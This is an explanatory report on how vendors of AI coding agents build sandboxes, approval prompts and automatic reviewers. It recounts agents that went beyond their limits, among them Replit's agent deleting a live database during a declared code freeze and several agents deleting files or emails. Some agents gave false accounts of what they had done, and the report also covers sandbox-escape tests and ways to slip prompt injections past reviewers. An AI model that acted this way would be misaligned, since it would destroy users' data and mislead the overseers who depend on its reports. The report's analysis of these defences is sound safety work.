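TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5*, from September 2026, tested four sandboxes with a fake project containing secrets. The testers told agents running on Claude models to escape, and turned off approval prompts so that only the sandbox could stop them. The six attacks included reading `.env`, deleting files outside the project and sending data to the internet.

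None of the sandboxes TNG tested blocked everything. Claude Code's built-in sandbox blocked attempts to write outside the project, but the agent read `.env` and sent its entire contents to an outside server. On Linux, nono couldn't protect a single file inside a folder that the agent was allowed to use, and its network limits needed careful setup. TNG's own container hid `.env` and restricted the network, but the agent could delete everything inside the container, though the developer's computer was unharmed.

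TNG's other tool, OMAC, did best. It blocked access to `.env` and to files outside the project, and sent network traffic through a proxy. TNG designed the test and made two of the four tools, so OMAC's success is weak evidence. OMAC also builds up its rules by prompting the user, which could bring back the approval fatigue that sandboxes are supposed to reduce.

The result for Claude Code may be worse than most users would experience, because the testers had turned prompts off, and Anthropic's documentation mentions prompts for network requests from sandboxed commands. But people rely on a sandbox most when prompts are off, so the leak is a serious concern for anyone who uses bypass mode with only the built-in protection.

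### Parts that vendors share

Vendors also publish safeguards that outsiders can reuse. Anthropic open-sourced its Sandbox Runtime (srt), and in May 2026 Willison judged it mature enough for "a proper go". Microsoft put Quicksand on GitHub, and Willison built one of the November prototypes on it.

OpenAI offers Codex's sandbox as a separate command. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) gives the example of using it to confine an MCP server, a program that supplies extra tools to an agent. Codex doesn't confine these servers by itself, but users can do so with the command.

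It is harder to show that a vendor took an idea from an add-on. An open-source hook called claude-code-safety-net, which Wang and colleagues date to 2025, interrupts only when a command matches a dangerous pattern. Claude Code's auto mode has a similar aim but relies on a model. Anthropic may have known about the hook, but complaints about too many prompts were common enough that the two could have been independent responses to them. Anthropic has also adopted the add-on format with its security-guidance plugin, which uses hooks to run a separate model review and return the findings to the agent.

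Other protections still come mostly from third-party tools. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs in a full virtual machine, while Claude Code on a developer's computer uses lighter operating-system restrictions. Developers who want to run Claude Code in a virtual machine can use Docker or Microsandbox. Sandboxes that work with several companies' agents also come mainly from third parties, perhaps because a vendor gains little from protecting its competitors' users.

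### Upkeep and trust

Add-ons that use hooks are limited by what the vendor's hooks can do, and Codex's first hooks couldn't support a command blocker. An organisation can also set Claude Code to run only the hooks in its managed settings, which disables any that developers installed themselves. External sandboxes depend less on the vendor, but they can still break. The README for nono, one such sandbox, reported that version 0.36.0 had interfered with logging in to Claude Code and that the developers hoped version 0.37.0 had fixed it. It also described nono as an early alpha without a security audit.

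Users also have to trust whoever wrote the add-on. A hook runs with the user's access and can read every command it checks, so a malicious update to a popular hook pack could steal secrets from everyone who installed it. Even Willison's two-command demonstration downloads and runs outside packages, with an option that skips the usual confirmation. Anyone can check open-source code for such problems, but most users won't read it. Willison has complained that sandbox products rarely have thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

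## How accidents lead to new safeguards

An add-on protects only the developers who install it, but after a public accident a vendor may change the product for everyone within days. Replit did this in July 2025. Its website lets people build an app by describing it to an agent. Replit also runs the finished app and stores its data, which mattered to both the accident and the fix.

### The Replit deletion, day by day

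The user was Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who sell software by subscription. He was building an app for SaaStr and posting about it on X. By the eighth day he had learned to watch for "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. He had the agent write an apology and found half-truths in it too, but he still liked discussing ideas with the agent.

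Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the live software. Companies usually enforce a freeze by locking the systems. Replit had no such lock, so Lemkin could only type it as an instruction. He did so repeatedly, with eleven warnings in capital letters, according to the account on SaaStr's site.

On day nine, 18 July, some of the agent's database queries came back empty, and it responded by running commands that deleted the live database. SaaStr lost its records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The agent could reach these records because Replit used a single database for both development and live data, which SaaStr admits it had not realised. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking". News reports repeated the phrase, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is itself generated text and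 may not describe the real cause.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that rolling the project back would not work. The Stack quoted a description of the rollback feature that includes "any database changes". Lemkin found on 19 July that the records could be recovered, according to Particle.news' *Replit CEO Apologizes and Rolls Out Guardrails After AI Deleted Production Database*. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while tessl (2025), in *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode*, credited Replit with the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge the agent's claim instead of relying on it.

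Lemkin had announced the deletion on X on 18 July, in a post that SFist (2025) reproduced. Two days later, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly that it was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, NDTV reported. He wrote that Replit had worked through the weekend and was starting to separate development databases from production ones, which hold live data. He said it would also improve rollbacks and build a "planning/chat-only mode", its own version of plan mode. Lemkin welcomed the changes, replying "Mega improvements - love it!"

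### When the promised changes arrived

The table gives the first release of each change and the time since Lemkin's post.

| Change | First release | Time since the post |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | 21 July 2025, as a beta for new apps | 3 days |
| Agent can consult Replit's documentation | By 1 August 2025 | 2 weeks |
| Rollback suggestions | 8 August 2025 | 3 weeks |
| Plan mode | 5 September 2025 | 7 weeks |

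Tessl reported that the separation arrived "on Monday", and the other dates come from Replit's changelogs for 1 August, 8 August and 5 September. Replit gave the agent access to the documentation in direct response to the false claim about rollbacks, since SaaStr thought the agent had been unable to look up how recovery worked.

Three days is very fast for a change to how a platform stores data, and Replit probably had a head start. It had said in a blog post on 15 May that it was introducing separate databases, according to a summary by Plushcap (2025), a site that condenses company blogs. Replit's changelog for 16 May listed a feature for restoring earlier versions of an app, but not separate databases. The accident seems to have sped up a safeguard that Replit had already chosen. Plan mode also existed already, in Claude Code.

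Existing apps had to wait longer. SaaStr understood that Replit would migrate them automatically, and Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases* describes a beta for new apps that Replit planned to extend to all users. Under Replit's current documentation, a newer app gets a production database automatically when its owner first publishes it, as long as the development database contains data. The owner of an app with an older database has to turn on a setting while publishing. Some older apps also shared a database with copies people had made of them, including the published versions of both. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the accident.

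Users reported problems even after the separation. In an undated forum thread, *Agent deleted data from a paying customer!*, a developer wrote that the agent had deleted a customer's data twice and that a support ticket had gone unanswered for 24 hours. Another user suspected that the live app was still using the development database, which the agent could change. If so, the app's setup bypassed the safeguard. In *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, a user complained that Replit had provided tools without explaining to non-programmers why or how to use them, so the people who most needed the separation may not have known about it.

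Plan mode got a better reception. When someone asked for honest reviews in *Plan Mode is 3 months old*, one user begged Replit to keep it, although the person asking found its billing unclear. But plan mode solved only part of Lemkin's problem. SaaStr pointed out that it let users keep talking to the agent during a freeze but did not enforce the freeze once they went back to building.

Replit has since moved away from a separate mode. Its planning guide tells users to ask for a plan in plain language and to say explicitly if they don't want the agent to carry it out, so users again rely partly on their instructions to make the agent wait.

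### Removing access instead of asking

During the code freeze, the agent was told not to change a database that it still had the ability to change. Separating the development and production databases removed that ability. Replit apps find their database through a setting called `DATABASE_URL`. In the agent's sessions, this setting now points to the development database, and only the published app gets the production address. The agent can still read live data through a read-only copy. If it forgets the freeze and runs a command to delete every record, the command deletes test data.

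Some risk remains when the owner publishes a new version, because Replit then applies the agent's changes to the structure of the database, such as a deleted column, to the live data as well. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the owner's approval, so the protection depends on the owner reading the prompt. The restriction also covers only databases that Replit manages. If an app keeps its live data with another company and the agent has the key, the restriction probably doesn't protect that data.

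A later experiment tested whether the shared database caused the accident. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built ROGUE-AI, a system that recreates reported accidents offline. In its version of the Replit case, the agent must repair a broken search page during a code freeze. The project's automated tests rebuild the table of executives in the production database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes all 1,206 records. A second version is identical except that the tests use a temporary database.

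Agents running on five current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database, and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one. Both versions had a declared freeze, so the difference came from the database. The experiment doesn't reproduce the original chain of events, because Lemkin's agent was reportedly reacting to empty queries, not running tests. Codex and Claude Code, tested as finished products, stopped to ask for permission and wiped nothing, though each had only three attempts.

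Wang, Alam and colleagues then tested different kinds of warning on the accidents that each model had repeated most often. Without a warning, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions. Repeating the rule in the user's message lowered this to 67% to 80%. A note after each tool output worked better if it gave both the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the production database. That cut harm to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but another model still caused harm in 62% of sessions. A specific warning at the right moment can clearly help, but someone has to know about the hazard to write it. Across all the recreated accidents, removing the hazard itself cut harm to 1% or less for every model.

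### Later accidents and the vendors' answers

Few later accidents have as clear a record of the vendor's response as Replit's. The table compares Replit's accident with five others. Where the response is listed as "Not established", the vendor may still have acted, because vendors often change a product without mentioning the accident that prompted the change.

| Accident | Reported cause | How it became public | Vendor's answer | Delay |
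|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Agent could change live data | Victim's posts on X, then wide news coverage | New default for new apps, later plan mode | 3 days to 7 weeks |
| Amazon cloud outage, 2025 | Agent deleted and recreated an environment, according to news reports | News reports in 2026 | Denial, with blame on access settings | Answered in 2026 |
| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | Claude Code ran a deletion command with an old record of what to delete | Victim's own article | Not established | Not established |
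| Photo deletion by Claude Cowork, 2026 | Agent deleted a folder while organising a desktop | Post on X by the victim's husband | Not established | Not established |
| iCloud deletion by Claude Cowork, 2026 | Agent copied empty placeholders and deleted the originals | Bug report on GitHub | Not established | Not established |
| OpenClaw email deletion, 2026 | Agent lost an instruction during a long session | News coverage of the victim, a safety director at Meta | Not established | Not established |

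A vendor can accept part of the explanation for an accident and still reject the blame. When news reports attributed the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, Amazon replied that the AI had not taken down its cloud service and pointed to misconfigured access controls. Replit's problem also involved access, since its agent could reach data it did not need. But Replit had set up that access for every customer, so it could hardly treat the problem as one customer's mistake.

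At DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, an AI coding agent ran `terraform destroy`. Terraform creates and removes cloud services, and keeps a file listing the ones it manages. The command removes every service on that list, so running it with the wrong file can take down a live system. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the incident in "How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS", published on 6 March 2026, according to Software Mansion's *Security*. *Security* lists the incident as an example of an agent acting on real systems without enough guardrails. In his title, Grigorev takes responsibility for the mistake, and the wording suggests that he paid for at least some of the repair himself.

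Claude Cowork deleted users' files in two separate incidents. In one, Nick Davidov asked it to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted a folder with all the photos from her camera. In the other, Apple's iCloud had moved documents online, leaving empty placeholder files on the computer. The agent copied the placeholders to a new folder and deleted the originals. Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated the second case with Codex and Claude Code, and both lost the files in all three of their attempts. Approval prompts were turned off, but a prompt might not have helped, because the user checked the copies and found no problem.

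When the same team tried a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, it no longer made this mistake. A better model can therefore be part of a vendor's remedy for an accident, whether or not the vendor had that accident in mind. This remedy is weaker than Replit's because the agent can still delete the files, and no setting shows users whether they are protected.

In the OpenClaw case, the user had told the agent only to suggest which emails to delete. As the session grew, the software shortened the conversation to make room, and the instruction was lost. The agent then deleted more than 200 emails. Permission to read the mailbox but not delete from it would have prevented this. Stronger wording would not have helped, because the instruction was no longer in the model's context.

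### What larger collections of incidents show

Three collections published in 2026 go beyond the famous cases, though each one gathers and counts different things.

ROGUE-AI used AI agents to search the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. The agents found 253 and checked each against the most detailed source available, which led to corrections in 76 records, usually to a number, date or model name. Sources contradicted two records, including a widely shared story that an agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster's investigation blamed the deletion on human error. After further exclusions, 199 incidents remained, 67 of them involving coding agents. Prompt injection caused 27 of the 67, and in another 21 the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or folder.

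Wang, Alam and colleagues report that their system reproduced the harm in 89% of its 108 recreations. That figure includes runs with older and weaker models, and recreations the system adjusted after a first failure. In the main runs, at least one of the five current models repeated the harm in 57 of the 108 recreations, or 53%. The lower figure is more useful to a vendor deciding what to fix now.

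The filesystem study, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), covers only damage to files. It uses 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, 205 of them GitHub issues. It classes 158 as incidents with confirmed harm and 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated an attack. The other 83 described weaknesses with no demonstrated damage, so the analysis of harm uses the remaining 207. Agents overwrote or altered files in 44% of those reports, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was at least partly permanent.

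It was also not unusual for an agent to give a false account of what it had done, as Lemkin's did. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account.

Zhong and colleagues used these reports to design a safeguard, YoloFS. It holds an agent's file changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and it saves earlier states so that the agent can inspect and undo its mistakes. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes stayed in the separate area, where the user could reject them. A similar design could help with jobs like organising a desktop, where the agent needs permission to move and delete files. However, YoloFS runs on Linux and cannot hold back changes to a remote database.

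Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Impossible to hide secret*, studied what developers say on Reddit about AI-based code editors and similar tools. They used a language model to find posts about security or privacy, then checked its selection by hand and kept 446. Of these, 297 concerned security. Unauthorised file operations appeared in 43.1% of the security posts, including 28.3% that described deleted files or folders. Neither figure includes the Replit deletion, because the study puts damage to live systems in a different category. About 15% of the security posts raised general worries, sometimes without a specific incident behind them.

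When no vendor steps in, people reply to these posts with their own advice. Akhond and colleagues found 1,318 comments with practical suggestions, most often to tighten the tool's settings (345 comments), check the code by hand (239) or use version control (232). Only 74 suggested contacting the vendor or changing the version of the tool. Most of this advice leaves the work to individual developers, and it helps only those who read it.

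### Why some accidents change products

Lemkin's prominence helped bring about Replit's quick and specific response. He had an audience of people who buy and sell software, he published screenshots as events unfolded, and Masad's reply began, "We saw Jason's post." The developer in the Replit forum thread also reported lost customer data but was still waiting for support after a day. But Grigorev and Davidov published under their own names too, so having a named victim isn't enough to explain Replit's response.

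It also mattered that the remedy was obvious. Software companies have long kept test data apart from live data, and Replit had announced the same separation in May. Other accidents have no such simple fix. An agent can't organise a desktop without access to the files, and a cloud engineer sometimes wants to destroy a set of services. In these cases a vendor has to use a weaker check or make the action reversible.

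Replit could also act alone, because it controlled the agent, the database and the hosting. Anthropic could add a warning to Claude Code before `terraform destroy`, but it does not run its customers' Amazon accounts, so it could not give every customer a separate production account. It also does not decide how iCloud represents a file. Control over the whole platform does not guarantee a product change, though. Amazon makes Kiro and runs the cloud service that went down, but its public response was mainly about who was to blame.

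These explanations rest on a handful of famous cases, which, like bug reports, are tilted towards serious harm. A fix is also easier to connect to an accident when the chief executive announces the two together. Larger collections are biased too. Wang, Alam and colleagues warn that their catalogue probably over-represents incidents people like to write about, and that the number of incidents per vendor likely reflects how many users it has and how open they are.

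Publicity can also lead vendors to focus on the wrong problem. Of the 89 attacks in the ROGUE-AI catalogue that researchers demonstrated on real products, 76 used prompt injection. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in actual use, only two used prompt injection, and 62 involved no attacker. Successful attackers may go unnoticed, so the true share of attacks could be higher. But a vendor that responded mainly to published demonstrations would build defences against prompt injection, which would not have protected Lemkin's database.

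## How vendors replace approval prompts with sandboxes and automatic review

A vendor can learn from its usage data how people respond to a safeguard, and so detect that it is failing before an accident happens. Anthropic found that developers approved nearly every approval prompt, and OpenAI found that some developers wrote rules to avoid the prompts. Both companies then built features that interrupt the user less often.

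### From approval counts to a sandbox

Claude Code launched with approval prompts as its main defence. Anthropic thought these suited developers, who can usually read a command and judge its risk. But approval fatigue appeared within weeks, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026). Users accepted about 93% of the prompts.

The figure was a reason to show fewer prompts, regardless of how many approvals were careless and how many were for harmless commands. Asking about a harmless command wastes the user's time, and a prompt offers no protection if the user approves it without reading it. Anthropic still needed another way to stop the occasional dangerous command.

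The shift away from approval prompts started with Claude Code's built-in sandbox. Commands in the sandbox can read files and change those in the project folder, but they can't access the network unless someone allows it. Claude Code no longer has to ask for approval of each command that stays within these limits. In internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

That figure counts interruptions and doesn't measure harm. A sandboxed command can still wreck the project folder, and TNG's testers got an agent to send out a password file from inside this sandbox. Anthropic also calls sandboxing "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. Deploying a website or changing a shared database requires such access, so some of the riskiest actions still produced a prompt.

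### Why vendors want fewer interruptions

The safety argument for fewer prompts is that people pay more attention to them when they are rare. People who get tired of prompts may also turn them off. Trębacz and colleagues warn that frustrated Codex users switch to Full Access mode, where the sandbox no longer blocks anything. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted Claude Code's auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward turning prompts off.

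Fewer interruptions also make the product easier to sell. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, uses auto mode to run research agents overnight, which wouldn't work if they stopped every few minutes. Anthropic advertises that the mode makes models such as Claude Opus 5 more practical to leave running for hours. It also reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode may not have caused the increase, because developers who already delegate a lot of work are probably the most likely to turn it on.

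Both vendors have also stopped charging many users for the review. Anthropic did so in August 2026 for its individual and team plans. In October, OpenAI stopped counting Auto-review against the usage allowance of people signed in with a ChatGPT account, according to *OpenAI四连更！API最高档付费砍半，Auto-review全面免费* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. This helps safety as well as sales, because people would have another reason to avoid the reviewer if it used up their allowance and bypass mode didn't.

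Vendors want to reduce both interruptions and serious accidents, but these goals conflict when an interruption is worth having. Vendors can count interruptions every day but rarely observe a serious accident, so they have much better data for reducing interruptions than for reducing accidents.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's account of auto mode, published on 25 March 2026, includes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a name pattern and tried to delete them.

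In auto mode, Claude Code first checks whether an action needs review. Tools that only read or search files run immediately, as does any action that matches a narrow allow rule, such as one for a code formatter. Claude Code ignores broad allow rules, such as one that permits every Python command, while auto mode is on. Edits inside the project folder also skip review, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control. The branch deletion is a shell command with no matching rule, so it goes to the reviewer.

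The reviewer starts with a fast filter that answers only yes or no to whether it should block the action. The filter is instructed to err on the side of blocking, and it uses little compute because it produces no reasoning. If it allows the action, the command runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same material again with a different final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. This slower check mostly approves harmless actions that the filter flagged.

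For both checks, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code withholds the agent's prose. It also withholds tool output, because an attacker's hidden instructions would arrive there, but this removes some useful facts too. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", for example, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a real list or made it up.

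Anthropic also tried adding the agent's prose and tool outputs, which made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. Given only the tool calls, the reviewer caught the most, but it also blocked actions that the user had plainly requested. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, the reviewer now also receives the project's CLAUDE.md file and, before a command that could discard unsaved changes, a notice of whether there are any.

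The automatic reviewer compares the action with a list of things to block, looks for an exception, and then considers what the user authorised. For example, if a user makes a vague request and the agent tries to delete branches from a server, the reviewer should refuse. The deletion is destructive and hard to reverse, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

A user can often lift such a refusal by saying specifically what they want. To allow a force push, which overwrites the history on a shared server, the user has to name the branch, and the permission normally covers only one push. For some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, no message is supposed to be enough, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

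Users can also add restrictions, such as "don't push", and the reviewer should block pushes it would otherwise allow. The reviewer checks the conversation for these restrictions before each decision, so a restriction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long session, much as OpenClaw lost its instruction not to delete emails. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any action that must never happen.

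After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. In the branch example, it could ask which branches the user meant. If the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In an unattended session, where there is nobody to ask, the March version shut down the session at that point. The current version refuses the action but lets the agent continue with other work.

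Auto mode has further checks for agents that delegate work to other agents. The second agent receives its task as if a user had typed it, so even an unauthorised task would look legitimate to it. The reviewer therefore examines the task before the first agent hands it over. It also examines the second agent's actions at the end, in case something the agent read while working caused it to act against the user. A separate scanner checks tool outputs for hidden instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the main agent reads the output.

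### What the first tests found

Anthropic tested the reviewer on ordinary actions by its employees, on dangerous actions that Claude Code had actually attempted, and on artificial attempts to leak data. The table shows how often the reviewer made mistakes.

| Test set | Actions | Mistake counted | Fast filter only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee use | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
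| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the wrong refusals, but it also lets through more than twice as many overeager actions and three times as many leaks. Anthropic examined the overeager actions that the reviewer missed and found that it had usually identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed. In one case, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change made the reviewer worse overall.

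The 17% figure is the most important result and the least certain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Of 10,000 actions, 10 would be dangerous. With both checks, auto mode would stop about 8 of these and let 2 through. It would also wrongly block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions, so only about one refusal in six would prevent any harm.

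That ratio is less of a problem than it sounds because the agent can usually find another way to do the task after a wrong refusal. With the fast filter alone, auto mode would probably stop one more dangerous action but block about 850 harmless ones. Few people would put up with that for long, and those who returned to bypass mode would lose all protection.

### Bypass mode or a careful reviewer

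Whether two missed actions out of ten is acceptable depends on what the user did before. Auto mode is safer than bypass mode, where all ten would normally have run, but less safe than review by a careful person who read each command and might have stopped all ten. Anthropic concedes this and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

The test on 52 overeager actions can't show how the reviewer compares with a person. Some of the actions were included because an employee refused them, so people would score perfectly on those. Others were included because someone flagged them only afterwards.

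Anthropic published a direct comparison of human approval and auto mode in August 2026. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and at some point in each session it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed.

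The study is good evidence against relying on routine approval, but the testers weren't working on their own projects, and developers may look more closely at a command that could delete their own work. The study also used commands meant to be obviously dangerous, and auto mode still allowed 11% of them.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

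Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting malicious actions into coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had withheld some attacks from Anthropic, and the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had used.

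### How Codex's Auto-review differs

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in late April 2026, about a month after Anthropic published its account of auto mode. Auto-review mainly handles requests to go outside the sandbox, whereas auto mode works with or without a sandbox.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After the refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three, which is the basis for OpenAI's claim that Codex stops roughly 200 times less often.

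Auto-review's reviewer also receives more information than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its input usually includes the agent's visible messages and the output of relevant tools, and it can look up missing facts as long as it changes nothing. It could therefore check whether "job abc123" exists. But hidden instructions in a tool's output can also reach the reviewer, which is the risk Anthropic chose to avoid.

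The two products handle refusals in similar ways. Codex also tells its agent to find a safer path, and ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten among the last fifty reviews. The user can approve a refused action for a single retry. The reviewer still checks the retry, and may refuse it if the policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of decision.

OpenAI reported that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Anthropic reported 83% for auto mode, but it used real cases, so the two numbers don't show which reviewer is better. Auto-review also stopped 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included attacks that deleted or altered data, although OpenAI considered most of the additional misses not serious enough to block. OpenAI's testers also found ways to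 mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to compare the two products in July. The testers hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read, and ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

Most of that difference probably comes from the models and not the reviewers. In bypass mode, which has no reviewer, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against recent Claude models, so auto mode could prevent very few more. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded in Full Access mode, and the rate was much lower with Auto-review. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

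### What Anthropic learned from its own incidents

Anthropic tuned the auto mode reviewer to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes because its incident log contained specific cases of both from internal testing. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In another, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database. Outsiders can't check how well the log represents what goes wrong, but it gave Anthropic realistic cases that it could not have got from public complaints.

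Auto mode later stopped similar actions inside the company. An agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a cluster runs its programs, and had queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs. A third needed read-only access to billing data but tried to grant a role with full administrative control. Anthropic chose these successes for its announcement, so they show what the reviewer can catch but not how often it catches such actions.

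A better reviewer might not stop attacks that trick the user into entering a malicious prompt. In a February 2026 test, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like ordinary setup instructions. One step told the agent to read the colleague's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude complied 24 times. Checks that depend on the user's intent had nothing unusual to detect, because the user had entered the instruction.

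*Ajar* (2026) describes a related pattern that researchers found in auto mode in September. They got the agent to propose particular actions by placing instructions in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, and auto mode blocked some of these actions. When they put the same instructions in the user's input, auto mode allowed every action they presented. A check on user intent should behave this way when the user understands the request, but it gives little protection to someone who pastes in a stranger's prompt. The rule against sending secrets outside, which a user's request isn't supposed to override, should help in such cases if the reviewer recognises the leak.

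Anthropic concluded that it should limit what an agent can reach before trying to influence what the agent does. An agent can't read credentials kept outside its sandbox or connect to an address the sandbox blocks, no matter who wrote the prompt.

These limits can fail too. Claude Cowork's sandbox had to allow connections to Anthropic's own servers because the product can't work without them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting any request that doesn't use the session's own access token.

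### Do any products check the user's intent?

Wang and colleagues, who surveyed security plugins, also counted the safeguards in 21 agent products and 59 research papers as of April 2026. Some products and papers appear in more than one row of the table.

| Safeguard | Products | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent can reach | 16 | 4 |
| Approval prompts | 15 | 5 |
| Written policies | 14 | 13 |
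| Labels for trusted and untrusted data | 0 | 8 |
| Automatic checks against the user's intent | 0 | 5 |

They conclude that vendors have learned from experience to rely on people, while researchers keep pursuing automatic defences that nobody deploys. They also argue that people will remain necessary even as models improve, because a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out facts that no model can work out, and because an attacker who can fool the agent may also fool a second model that guards it.

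The zero in the last row is hard to reconcile with auto mode. Wang and colleagues define this kind of check, which they call intent anchoring, as checking the agent's actions against the user's ordinary request, without requiring the user to make any security decisions. Auto mode does much the same, since its reviewer reads the user's messages and decides whether they authorise an action. Anthropic had described it publicly by 25 March, before the survey's cut-off. Auto-review also considers intent, but it appeared so late in April that the survey could reasonably have missed it.

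The survey's exclusion of defences that involve no human can't explain the zero, because a human supplies the request in auto mode, just as in the research systems. Users did have to turn auto mode on, which is a security decision of a sort, but they make it once and not for every action.

A better defence is that auto mode's check is narrower, but the definition doesn't require a product to check every action. Auto mode mainly uses the user's intent to judge actions that look risky, so a harmless action unrelated to the task could pass. TaskShield, one of the research systems, checks whether each action serves the user's task. The survey's list of Claude Code's safeguards includes prompts, saved approvals and the sandbox but not auto mode, so the researchers most likely overlooked it or recorded Claude Code's features before March.

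Either way, the count of zero no longer supports the claim that vendors have rejected automatic checks. Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, also has an auto mode, and *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) cites its documentation. The argument about missing facts is better supported. When someone types "Clean up the PR", a reviewer can't be sure whether the user would accept a force push, and Anthropic's tests found that its reviewer makes mistakes most often in cases like this.

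The other zero still looks right for Claude Code. Its users can list trusted websites and storage locations, and its scanner can attach a warning to suspicious text, but neither feature gives data a label that stays with it for the rest of the session. If the agent copies a sentence from an untrusted web page into a file and reads the file an hour later, nothing marks that sentence as untrusted.

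## How vendors choose which safeguards are on by default

A developer who never opens the settings gets only the safeguards that the vendor has turned on. Vendors have chosen different defaults, and several changed theirs during 2026.

### What a new user gets

The table shows how six coding agents behave on a user's own computer before the user changes any settings. Zed is a code editor with its own agent. "Sandbox off" means the vendor offers a sandbox but the user has to turn it on.

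| Tool | As of | Approval prompts | File limits | Network limits | Automatic review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | June 2026 | Before edits outside the project or network use | Commands can write only to the project and temporary folders | No network for commands | Off |
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.283 | Few, such as before the first read outside the project | Sandbox off | Sandbox off | On |
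| GitHub Copilot | October 2026 | Before edits, destructive commands and web access (command-line version) | Sandbox off | Sandbox off | Off (VS Code) |
| Cursor | October 2026 | Mainly when the agent wants to go ahead after the reviewer refuses | Sandboxed commands can write only to the project and temporary folders | Only common developer sites | On for actions outside the sandbox |
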